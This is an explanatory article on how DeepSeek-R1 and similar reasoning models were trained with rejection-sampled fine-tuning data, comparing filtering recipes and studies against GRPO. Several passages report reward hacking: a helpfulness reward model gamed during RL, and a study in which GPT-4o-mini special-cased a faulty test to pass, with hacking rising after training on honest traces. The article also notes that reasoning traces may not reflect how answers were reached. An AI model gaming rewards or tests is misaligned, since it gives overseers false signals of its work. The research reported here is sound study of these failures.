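# Rejection-sampled fine-tuning data in DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models

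## Where the data fits in the training of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, check the result and start over. Part of its training text came from an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of a model) in the same project. DeepSeek generated several worked solutions to each problem with that checkpoint, kept the correct ones, and trained a model to reproduce them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that describes the method, reports that this produced about 600,000 reasoning traces, and that the company added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. This round of training took place between two rounds of reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*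 (2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as later models trained in much the same way.

### Sampling, checking and keeping

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Pre-training on web pages and books gives it a general ability to continue text. Developers then shape that ability, mostly with two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses by raising the probability of each token in the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the example response, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). The examples have to come from people or a model, and the model being trained picks up their mistakes and style as well as their content.

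Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example responses. The model samples its own, a reward function gives each one a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the score can come from a verifier, a program or model that checks whether a response is correct. R1's verifiers are mostly plain programs. One compares the final answer, which the model has to put in a box, with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Another runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its RL problems because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

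Rejection sampling uses the same kind of verifier, but to select examples for SFT. Suppose the prompt is 17 × 24, the reference answer is 408, and the model gives four responses. The first computes 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408. The second computes 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracts 17 to get 408. The third miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58 and ends at 398. The fourth computes 24 × 10 + 24 × 7 = 240 + 168 = 408. The developer discards the third response and uses the other three, including their working, as SFT examples. The check covers only the final number, so a response with two errors that cancel out would also pass.

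The idea is older than R1. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on many questions, fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. The model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied a single round of this method to grade-school mathematics and called it rejection sampling fine-tuning. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.7% with this method, compared with 35.9% after ordinary SFT.

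Zelikman and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on kept samples approximates a simple form of RL. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient of the expected reward (the direction in which to move the model's parameters) is the average, over sampled responses, of the reward times ∇ log p(response | prompt). Wrong responses therefore contribute zero, and each right response contributes the same gradient as SFT on that response. The difference is that fine-tuning takes many training steps on one fixed batch of the model's old responses instead of sampling fresh ones as the model changes.

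The RL algorithm that DeepSeek used, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also uses the failures. It scores each response relative to the group of responses to the same prompt, by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the multiplication example, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.43. The correct responses score about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73, so training makes the mistake less likely, whereas rejection sampling would only have left the wrong response out. If all four responses had been correct, rejection sampling would have kept them all, but the prompt would have given GRPO no signal because every reward would have equaled the mean.

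### R1-Zero and its shortcomings

DeepSeek first tried training without SFT. It applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reason, DeepSeek writes in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), is that solutions written by people often leave out reflection and verification, so a model that learns to copy them may never explore better ways of reasoning. The reward was based on correctness and format, and the format part required the model to put its thinking between a pair of tags. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because, over a long RL run, a model may find ways to score well on them without doing what its developers want, which is called reward hacking.

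This worked for reasoning. One of the main tests is AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for strong American high-school students, scored by pass@1, the average share of single attempts that are correct. In the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's score rises from 15.6% to 71.0% during training; the revised version, with the *Nature* text, reports 77.9%. However, V3-Base had already seen plenty of worked reasoning before RL began, so the model didn't learn to reason from nothing. The *Nature* supplement acknowledges that the pre-training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

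R1-Zero was still a poor product. Its traces were hard to read and switched between languages, which DeepSeek suspects is because the base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English. Its closing summary gave only the final answer. It was also weak at following instructions and handling everyday requests. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, is a fair comparison because it was built from the same base. On IF-Eval, a test of following format instructions, V3 scored 86.1 and R1-Zero scored 46.6. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model picks the better of two responses to everyday requests, V3 scored 70.0 and R1-Zero scored 24.7. This is about what one would expect, since R1-Zero's reward didn't depend on how well it handled everyday requests such as writing a letter.

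R1-Zero beats the finished R1 on some hard reasoning tests. It scores 75.8 against 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.1 against 78.8 on the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad. The longer pipeline that followed therefore had aims besides improving reasoning. Much of it was meant to make the model easier to use, and DeepSeek describes the motive for the first stage as "primarily product-driven".

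### The four stages of R1

To train R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and began with a cold start, a small round of SFT on reasoning traces before any RL. R1-Zero wrote multiple solutions for each of several thousand prompts, and DeepSeek kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format, which is rejection sampling on a small scale. DeepSeek-V3 then refined the wording and translated passages in other languages into the language of the question. Human annotators also rewrote some traces in a conversational first-person voice, a language model imitated those in further rewrites, and people checked the output. The resulting checkpoint is DeepSeek-R1-Dev1.

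DeepSeek puts the size of the cold-start set at "thousands" of samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives more than 100,000, but DeepSeek's own figure is the better one to use. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the model reasons, says the exact composition of the set remains unknown.

DeepSeek then ran RL, much as for R1-Zero, on reasoning problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, all with answers that a program can check. It added one new reward, for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language, and summed this with the accuracy reward. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeek-R1* shows that consistency fell steadily without the new reward and remained stable with it, though the reward slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek ran this stage until performance on reasoning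 tasks converged, producing Dev2.

DeepSeek added another round of SFT after Dev2 because the reasoning RL had rewarded only what a verifier can check. Dev2 could reason and mostly stay in one language, but tasks such as writing a poem or answering an open-ended question have no reference answer. DeepSeek considers SFT crucial for such tasks, since a reliable reward is hard to define and RL alone invites reward hacking. It also thinks SFT alone would have fallen short, because the long reasoning patterns emerged through RL. The 800,000 SFT examples therefore combine Dev2's correct traces, which carry over those patterns, with examples of writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on the whole mixture, rather than training Dev2 further, to produce Dev3. Creating the SFT data took far less compute than the RL, about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours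 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero and R1 together.

The last stage was another round of RL, this time on all kinds of tasks. DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for reasoning problems but now used two reward models for general requests, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, both trained on ranked responses. The helpfulness score covers only the final summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning before it, while the harmlessness score covers both the reasoning and the summary. The checkpoint at the end of this stage is DeepSeek-R1.

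### From Dev2 to Dev3

The revised paper includes scores for the intermediate checkpoints, and comparing Dev2 with Dev3 isolates the effect of the SFT round on 800,000 examples. The scores below cover five of the benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
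| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several programming languages | 49.6 | 12.2 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | A judge model's preference, adjusted for length | 70.0 | 24.7 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| C-Eval | Chinese multiple-choice exam questions | 86.5 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.3 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The 4.1-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to a little over one problem, because the test has only 30. DeepSeek averaged over 64 attempts at each problem, which removes most of the luck in individual attempts but doesn't make up for the small number of problems. Results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, also suggest a modest effect. From Dev2 to Dev3, the score on hard problems rose from 30.4 to 33.2, while the score on medium ones slipped from 81.8 to 81.4. The reasoning RL just before had raised both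 scores much more, from 23.2 to 30.4 and from 73.3 to 81.8. The SFT round seems to have preserved the reasoning ability that RL had built, and perhaps added a little. Even preserving it is notable, because Dev3 started over from the base model and had only Dev2's written traces to learn from.

The big change from Dev2 to Dev3 is in Aider-Polyglot, where the score rises 19.2 points. The most likely cause is the software-engineering examples (program repair and front-end web development) that DeepSeek included among the other 200,000, rather than the reasoning traces. The published scores can't confirm this. DeepSeek reports no run on only the reasoning traces or only the other examples, so differences between Dev2 and Dev3 can only be attributed to the mixture as a whole.

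DeepSeek took part of the non-reasoning data from the set it had used to fine-tune V3, and on four of the five benchmarks Dev3 scores closer to V3 than Dev2 does. This is true of the scores that fell as well as those that rose. C-Eval dropped from 91.9 to 86.4, close to V3's 86.5, and SimpleQA dropped from 28.2 to 24.9, the same as V3. The exception is AIME, where the reasoning traces should matter most. The reused data may have moved the model toward V3's general behavior, good and bad, while the traces preserved its mathematical ability. The close matches could also be partly luck, and the fresh start from V3-Base may account for some of the lost knowledge.

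The final RL reversed both losses, bringing C-Eval back to 91.8 and SimpleQA to 30.1. It also raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6, whereas the SFT round between Dev2 and Dev3 had raised it by only 6.3 points. Some of that difference arises because the final RL trains directly against a model of which responses people prefer, and AlpacaEval similarly measures the preferences of a judge model. DeepSeek also found that its helpfulness reward model was open to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The rise to 87.6 therefore probably overstates how much more useful the model became.

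The gains in the table can't be divided neatly between SFT and RL, because the stages build on each other. The final RL may have gone as well as it did because Dev3 could already handle ordinary requests, or it may have been able to produce the same abilities in Dev2 without the SFT stage. A run that applied the final RL directly to Dev2 would help distinguish these explanations, but DeepSeek has not reported one.

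## How the examples are sampled, checked and filtered

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek first filtered the prompts, then discarded Dev2's responses that were hard to read, even if they were correct.

### From prompt to kept trace

The mathematics prompts come only from competitions held before 2023. DeepSeek also removed problems that shared a ten-word sequence with a benchmark question or its reference solution, to avoid training on the benchmarks it later reported results for. It acknowledges that this filter doesn't catch paraphrases. The science and logic questions come from public textbooks and online repositories.

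For the SFT data, DeepSeek added kinds of problems it hadn't used in RL, and some of these needed a model rather than a program to check them. DeepSeek doesn't report how many examples went through each kind of check.

For the cold-start data, DeepSeek parsed mathematical answers with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, before comparing them, because a plain text comparison would reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. Checking code requires test cases, which the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder don't publish. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from the two sites and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs, including large ones meant to make slow solutions time out. DeepSeek then ran known correct solutions and discarded any test they failed. From the remaining tests, it selected those that exposed known incorrect solutions. DeepSeek describes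 both methods under the cold start, but presumably used them again for the larger dataset.

When a rule couldn't check a response, DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the response, and prompted it for an analysis followed by a verdict. The published example of this prompt defines a correct response as one that matches the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, without errors or omissions, and an incorrect one as having major errors or missing the point entirely. A response with the right conclusion and one small slip fits neither definition, so the prompt doesn't settle how V3 should judge it. If the reference is only a short final answer, V3 also has no reference reasoning to compare against. DeepSeek found that this kind of judging works best when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence, and that it generalizes poorly to long or open-ended writing.

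The last filter is about style. Dev2's output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read", so DeepSeek dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, even when the answer was right. The rule about code blocks can't exclude all code, because the coding example DeepSeek published has several lines of Python in its trace. It probably applies to code formatted as a separate block.

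### The examples without a verifier

DeepSeek produced the other 200,000 or so examples differently. It reused some from V3's SFT data, which it had put together for a model that answers directly, so for some tasks it prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before answering. It left out the chain of thought for simple messages such as "hello".

DeepSeek specified that this thinking should use short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting, and should open by working out who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. In one published example, the user asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace sets out a possible underwater setting, a rhyme scheme and a twist before the poem begins. Human annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy. DeepSeek reports that such traces help the model detect format constraints and interpret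 requests more precisely, but gives no figures for this.

The mathematical traces in R1's fine-tuning data came from RL that rewarded correct answers, while the traces for everyday requests, such as poems, came from a chat model following instructions about how thinking should sound.

### What DeepSeek hasn't disclosed

DeepSeek doesn't report how many prompts it used for the reasoning data, how many responses it sampled for each, or what share passed. For science and logic, it must have left out many of the RL prompts or kept only some of the correct responses. The RL data included about 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic questions, but the SFT data has only 10,124 science examples and 10,395 logic examples. A capable model sampled several times per prompt would have produced far more correct responses than that. Mathematics has 395,285 SFT examples and 26,000 RL prompts, which would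 be about 15 kept responses per prompt if the prompts were the same, and fewer if DeepSeek added new ones.

The full dataset doesn't appear to be public either. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the SFT and RL data are released "at xxx", a placeholder DeepSeek never replaced with an address, and that reviewers received the data as an attachment. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* mentions only a data sample on GitHub. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *DeepSeek Transparency Report* credits the company with describing where its synthetic data came from, but not with disclosing information about the people who wrote or annotated data. It also finds that DeepSeek hasn't fully explained what data it acquired to develop R1 from V3.

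Prime Intellect (2025), a distributed-computing company, built a similar public dataset by sampling two million responses from the finished R1. It released all of them, including those its verifiers judged wrong, and kept about 900,000, or 45%, for SFT. A filter of this type can therefore remove more than half of what a strong model writes, though the 45% isn't an estimate of DeepSeek's acceptance rate, since the prompts, the model and the checks all differ. Prime Intellect also capped responses at 12,000 tokens. Fewer than 5% reached the cap, and most of those were wrong because the model had started repeating itself.

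### The size and cost of the dataset

DeepSeek does publish the number of examples and their average length by domain. The totals and shares below follow from those figures.

| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Total tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 2.41 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 1.57 | 36% |
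| Science | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 0.03 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 0.25 | 6% |
| All | 804,745 | 100% | 5,355 | 4.31 | 100% |

The 800,000 examples thus contain about 4.3 billion tokens, 92% of which are mathematics and code. General data makes up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, because a reply to an everyday request is much shorter than a worked competition problem. Its influence on the model is about 6% if the training code weights every token equally when averaging the loss, and 22% if it weights every example equally. DeepSeek doesn't specify which it used.

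The software-engineering examples may account for R1's gain in code editing between Dev2 and Dev3, and the table may indicate how many there are. The first four domains total about 627,000 examples, somewhat more than the 600,000 reasoning traces, while the general domain falls short of 200,000 by a similar amount. DeepSeek says the code domain includes debugging and project-oriented questions, so the difference of 20,000 to 30,000 may be the software-engineering data, though this is only a guess because the totals are so heavily rounded.

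Nearly all the examples are single exchanges (the average is 1.0 rounds), and DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit R1 in longer conversations.

DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours creating the SFT data, 3.4% of the project's total. It estimates the cost at $10,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This estimate leaves out the annotators' work and, more importantly, the RL that made Dev2 good enough to sample from, so a developer starting without such a model couldn't produce the same data for $10,000.

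### Qwen3's stricter filters

Alibaba's Qwen team put more of its published filtering for Qwen3 into the cold start. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team first removed queries that are hard to verify, such as questions with several parts or requests for general text, and queries that an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could answer correctly without a chain of thought. It also labeled each query by domain to keep the mix balanced. R1's description has no comparable step for removing easy prompts.

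Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote several responses to each remaining query, and human annotators assessed the responses where it kept failing. For the other queries, the team removed responses that

- had an incorrect final answer,
- repeated themselves substantially,
- appeared to guess without adequate reasoning,
- contradicted themselves between the trace and the summary,
- mixed languages or changed style inappropriately, or
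- looked too similar to items in the validation set.

R1's filters overlap with Qwen3's on correctness and language, and DeepSeek also screened its own cold-start data for repetition. Qwen3's filters for guessing and contradictions have no counterpart in R1's published recipe, and they catch problems that a check of the final answer can't. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek because Qwen3's cold-start set was deliberately small, so its team could filter more strictly. The Qwen3 report doesn't say how many responses each filter removed, so it's hard to know whether the extra filters mattered.

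### What a correctness check misses

A model is much more likely to guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question than to a numerical one. R1's science questions in RL had four to eight options. If a model can't solve a four-option question and picks at random, each response has a 25% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of eight responses passes is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Sampling more responses helps to find a correct solution to a hard problem, but it also makes it more likely that bad reasoning with a lucky answer gets into the data. Science is only 1% of R1's examples, so the damage is probably small.

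A correctness check also doesn't show how the generator produced a trace. When a model keeps failing on a problem, a developer can show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Zelikman and colleagues did this in STaR for the questions their model got wrong. The resulting trace is almost guaranteed to pass the check because the model was given the answer.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested how such traces affect a model trained on them. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 mathematics problems using two prompts. One contained only the problem, while the other also gave the answer and asked for a trace that arrives at it. They kept only correct traces and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set with the same settings. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems,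 the model trained on the ordinary traces scored 95.1, almost the same as before training, while the model trained on the answer-conditioned traces scored 78.9. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the model trained on ordinary traces scored 71.7 and the other scored 44.4.

The answer-conditioned traces were shorter, but length doesn't explain the drop. When Lee and colleagues cut the ordinary traces to matching lengths, the model trained on them still scored 95.0. The drop may have more to do with how early the answer appears. It first appeared within the first fifth of the trace in 47% of the answer-conditioned traces, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The model trained on the answer-conditioned traces also stated answers early on new problems, where it wasn't given the answer. It wrote longer traces than the other model and gave no answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems,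 compared with 0.4%.

Rejection sampling draws traces from p(trace | problem) and removes the incorrect ones. The correct traces keep their relative probabilities, and the model could write each of them without help. If the model is shown the answer, its traces instead come from p(trace | problem, answer), which can favor traces that it would rarely write at test time, when it has only the problem.

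However, showing the model the answer did little harm by itself, and most of the loss came from asking it to argue toward that answer. When Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt but told the model to derive it before stating it, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two more neutral instructions, it was 1.3 and 0.7. They also found a loss in code, where every kept solution passed its tests, but no loss on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Qwen3-8B already scored close to the maximum on MATH-500 and had little to gain from its own traces, so the size of the drop may be different for a base model learning to reason for the first time.

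R1's recipe seems to avoid this problem because, in DeepSeek's description, Dev2 receives only the prompt when it writes a response, and V3 receives the reference answer when it judges that response.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) describes a related experiment on traces that consider cheating but don't do it. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by hacking, which meant writing a special case for the faulty one. A system prompt encouraged hacking, and the model did it 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked the data by hand to remove hacks that the judge model had missed, which left 146 examples. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these without the encouraging prompt.

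The trained model hacked significantly more often on held-out problems of the same kind, even though no example contained a hack. When the researchers left the encouraging prompt in during training, hacking fell. The likely reason is that the model mentions the test cases in half of the traces, and in a third it states an intention to pass them. Without the prompt that explains this focus, the model probably learns to focus on the tests by default. GPT-4o also hacked more after training on the same data. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high rates, hacked less, but still more than with the prompt left in.

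This is a small study in one coding environment and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers didn't run the obvious comparison of training on the solutions without the traces, and they think this mechanism almost certainly isn't why leading models hack today. The study is still relevant to R1's recipe, because a filter that checks only the final answer leaves every abandoned plan in the traces it keeps.

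The style filters bring a different risk, because R1's first-person reasoning may "elicit unwarranted trust from users", as DeepSeek warns in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek adds that the reasoning's vividness mainly reflects its own engineering choices. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or no pronoun, and R1 writes "I" more often because the cold-start data used it. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also toned down humanlike descriptions of the model after peer review. None of R1's filters test whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. They select traces that read well and end in a correct answer, but a model could produce such a trace while relying on something it never wrote down.

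### Whether checking pays

The evidence on how much the correctness check contributes is mixed. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a paper on agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps), filtering 1,181 self-generated examples more than doubled the average score, from 0.205 to 0.421.

Two studies of ordinary reasoning traces found much less benefit from filtering. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a large series of experiments on building reasoning datasets, compared several ways of filtering a teacher model's answers. None was significantly better than no filtering, and the project omitted this step from its final dataset. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a model trained on long traces with wrong final answers scored only 3.2 points lower than one trained on correct traces. Shuffling or deleting steps in the traces lowered scores much more.

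The source of the examples probably explains much of this disagreement. In the two studies of reasoning traces, a student learned from a stronger model. A wrong trace from a strong teacher can still contain pages of sensible work, such as setting up the problem, trying an approach and checking it, before a mistake near the end. A student that doesn't yet reason at length can learn a lot from that work. A model trained on its own agent runs already has those habits, so a failed run adds little besides the mistake. A mistake may also spoil more of an agent run, since one bad early action affects everything after it.

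Filtering out a teacher's wrong answers also shifts the data toward easier problems, because the teacher tends to fail on the hard ones. This shift may cancel out some of the benefit of cleaner examples.

R1 looks more like the teacher-and-student case. Although DeepSeek generated the traces within the same project, it used them to train V3-Base, a far weaker reasoner than Dev2. The check may therefore have mattered less to R1's scores than its place in the recipe suggests, but DeepSeek hasn't published a run with the incorrect traces left in. It had little reason to skip the check, since it already had most of the reference answers and test cases from the RL stage.

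## What training on the kept samples does

Once the filtering is finished, training on the kept responses is ordinary SFT. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write the objective as

Σ log π(a | x), summed over all pairs (x, a) in D.

Training maximizes the sum of log π(a | x) over all pairs (x, a) in D, where D is the set of prompts x paired with sampled responses a that the verifier accepted, and π(a | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response a for prompt x.

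### When it is the same as RL

SFT on the kept samples approximates RL with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, as Zelikman and colleagues showed for STaR. The expected reward on a prompt is then its pass rate p, the total probability of all correct responses, and RL follows the gradient ∇p. The SFT gradient points in the same direction only while the model in training is also the one that generated the samples. After the first update, a developer would have to multiply each response's gradient by π(a | x) / π_old(a | x) to keep following ∇p, where π is the model in training and π_old is the model that generated the data, but SFT leaves this ratio out.

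The difference affects which methods the trained model uses. Suppose the old model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. The kept samples are 75% A and 25% B, and a model that fits them perfectly will use the methods in those proportions and never fail. RL has no target proportions, because any mixture of A and B earns full reward. The model samples A more often at first, so RL reinforces A more often, and A's lead over B tends to grow.

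In R1, the two gradients differ from the first step because the model being trained was V3-Base, while the reasoning traces came from Dev2. This stage is better understood as imitating Dev2's successes than as a low-compute form of RL.

### The surplus of easy prompts

If a developer keeps every correct response, a prompt contributes examples in proportion to its pass rate. With 16 samples per prompt, a prompt with a 90% pass rate yields 14.4 examples on average, and one with a 5% pass rate yields 0.8. The easy prompt therefore supplies 18 times as many examples, although the model has much less left to learn from it. About 44% of prompts with a 5% pass rate (0.95¹⁶) yield no examples.

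A common-sense remedy is to cap the number of examples per prompt, for instance by randomly picking at most four correct responses. The table shows the average number of examples from 16 samples.

| Kept per prompt | 90% pass rate | 5% pass rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct responses | 14.4 | 0.8 | 18 to 1 |
| At most four | 4.0 | 0.8 | 5 to 1 |
| At most one | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.8 to 1 |

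A cap discards correct solutions to easy problems, and some of those solutions may use different methods. It also doesn't help with hard prompts that yielded no correct response, which need more samples. To get four correct responses on average, a developer needs about 4 or 5 samples at a 90% pass rate and 80 at a 5% pass rate.

Equalizing the number of examples per prompt also changes what training optimizes. When the current model generates the data, keeping every correct sample gives a prompt with pass rate p the gradient ∇p, while keeping the same number from every prompt gives it ∇p / p, the gradient of log p. If every correct sample is kept, raising a pass rate from 45% to 90% counts nine times as much as raising one from 5% to 10%. With equal numbers per prompt, the two improvements count the same because both double the pass rate.

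DeepSeek mentions no cap for R1. The small science and logic sets suggest that it limited the examples somehow, but its description would also fit a dataset made up mostly of easy mathematics problems.

### Comparisons with GRPO

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO, using the same prompts and verifier. In each problem of the artificial task, the model is given a range of integers, has to filter and transform them in several steps (such as keeping the multiples of 7 and multiplying each by 3), and must answer with a single number, such as the count or the median. Chaudhry trained only a small set of parameters added to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pre-trained model, and used three random seeds for each method.

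For the fine-tuning runs, Chaudhry sampled 192 responses per prompt from the base model in a single round and kept all the correct ones. One set of 100 prompts had roughly equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. It produced 7,961 correct responses, but only 595 of them (7%) came from the 34 hard prompts. A second, curated set contained the 73 prompts from the first set that the base model had solved one to seven times in eight tries. These prompts are the most likely to produce the mix of right and wrong responses that GRPO needs.

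After training on the curated prompts, GRPO scored 77.8% on 300 new problems, compared with 66.9% for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. GRPO also led by 9.2 points on the mixed prompts and by 8.4 on a set of only easy ones. Poor settings for fine-tuning are unlikely to explain these gaps, because its settings came from a 27-run search, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work.

Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct responses barely changed its accuracy, which was 67.3% beforehand. Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of those, the fine-tuned models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but doesn't seem to have taught it to solve problems it could never solve before. The base model solved 98% of the first 100 test problems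 at least once in 64 attempts, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

The surplus of easy prompts could explain part of this gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Fine-tuning on the curated set worked no better than fine-tuning on the mixed set, but this is weak evidence that the choice of prompts is unimportant, because 26 of the 73 curated prompts were still easy and only 14 were hard. Chaudhry also kept every correct response again, so each easy prompt still supplied far more examples than each hard one. Chaudhry suggests capping the number of examples per prompt as a possible remedy but didn't test it.

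Stale data is another possible cause. Chaudhry ran three rounds of fine-tuning on the curated prompts, sampling new responses from the latest model before the second and third. This raised the score from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering about 30% of the gap. The 3.2-point gain is only slightly larger than the variation between machines, since evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by 2.3 points. The three-round version also took more training steps, which may explain part of the gain.

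Xiong and colleagues had found a much smaller gap in 2025. They too trained only on correct responses, but sampled new ones throughout training, with 1,024 prompts per iteration and four responses to each. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.6 before training, 52.3 with this method and 56.3 with GRPO. A version that restored the missing probability ratio and limited its effect on any single update reached 56.1. On a smaller Llama model, that version scored 27.6 and GRPO 28.4.

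The two results are compatible. Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000 problems and kept refreshing the responses, while Chaudhry's main runs trained for several epochs on one batch of responses to at most 100 problems. Fresh samples should also produce a small gap, because the average of ∇log π over a model's own responses to any prompt is zero. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, therefore leaves the expected direction of the update for that prompt unchanged and mainly reduces noise in the estimate. Penalizing failures should matter more when the samples are old or few.

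In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, an improved rejection-sampling method that trains only on correct responses learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and eventually fell behind. The variety of the model's responses had dropped quickly, and they think this left it with too few new approaches to learn from. They also found that most of GRPO's advantage over a plain RL algorithm came from ignoring prompts with only wrong responses. The plain algorithm gave each of those responses a reward of −1, which made them less likely without showing the model a better one.

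Both studies compare rejection sampling with RL as ways to improve the same model. R1 instead uses rejection sampling after RL, to transfer the gains to a new model. Dev2 had already learned from its failures during GRPO, so the fine-tuning only had to preserve the result. An experiment to test this use would train a second model on the traces of an RL-trained model and vary how it learns from them. Neither study does that, so if rejection sampling does worse than GRPO in Chaudhry's setting, that isn't evidence against how R1 uses it.

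### Restarting or continuing

After collecting the traces, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on them for two to three epochs, or passes through the data. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the batch size was 128, the maximum length was 32,768 tokens, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ along a cosine curve. The starting rate is about 17 times the one DeepSeek used for RL. If each item in a batch is one example, an epoch takes about 6,300 updates. The whole round covers roughly 9 to 13 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion in V3-Base's pre-training.

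DeepSeek used the same settings for the cold start, so Dev1 and Dev3 differ mainly in their data. DeepSeek trained Dev1 on several thousand traces that originated with R1-Zero, and it scored 59.0 on AIME 2024, about 19 points below R1-Zero. Dev3 was trained on the 800,000 examples and did slightly better than Dev2, the source of its reasoning traces. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to its small dataset. Rewriting the cold-start traces may also have hurt Dev1's performance, but the comparison suggests that a few thousand traces weren't enough to transfer the full ability to a fresh model.

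*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes how Tencent repeated R1's restart in a vision-language model for robots. After a first round of RL, the researchers sampled four responses per query from the model. They kept responses that scored high enough on the RL reward and whose reasoning another model rated as coherent, and they favored queries on which the samples agreed. This left about a million traces. They fine-tuned the earlier pre-trained checkpoint on these traces and on examples that answer directly, then ran a final stage of RL.

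A query with a 5% pass rate has only a 19% chance of producing at least one correct response in four samples. The preference for agreement probably removes more of the hard queries, so this dataset may lean even further toward easy ones than R1's.

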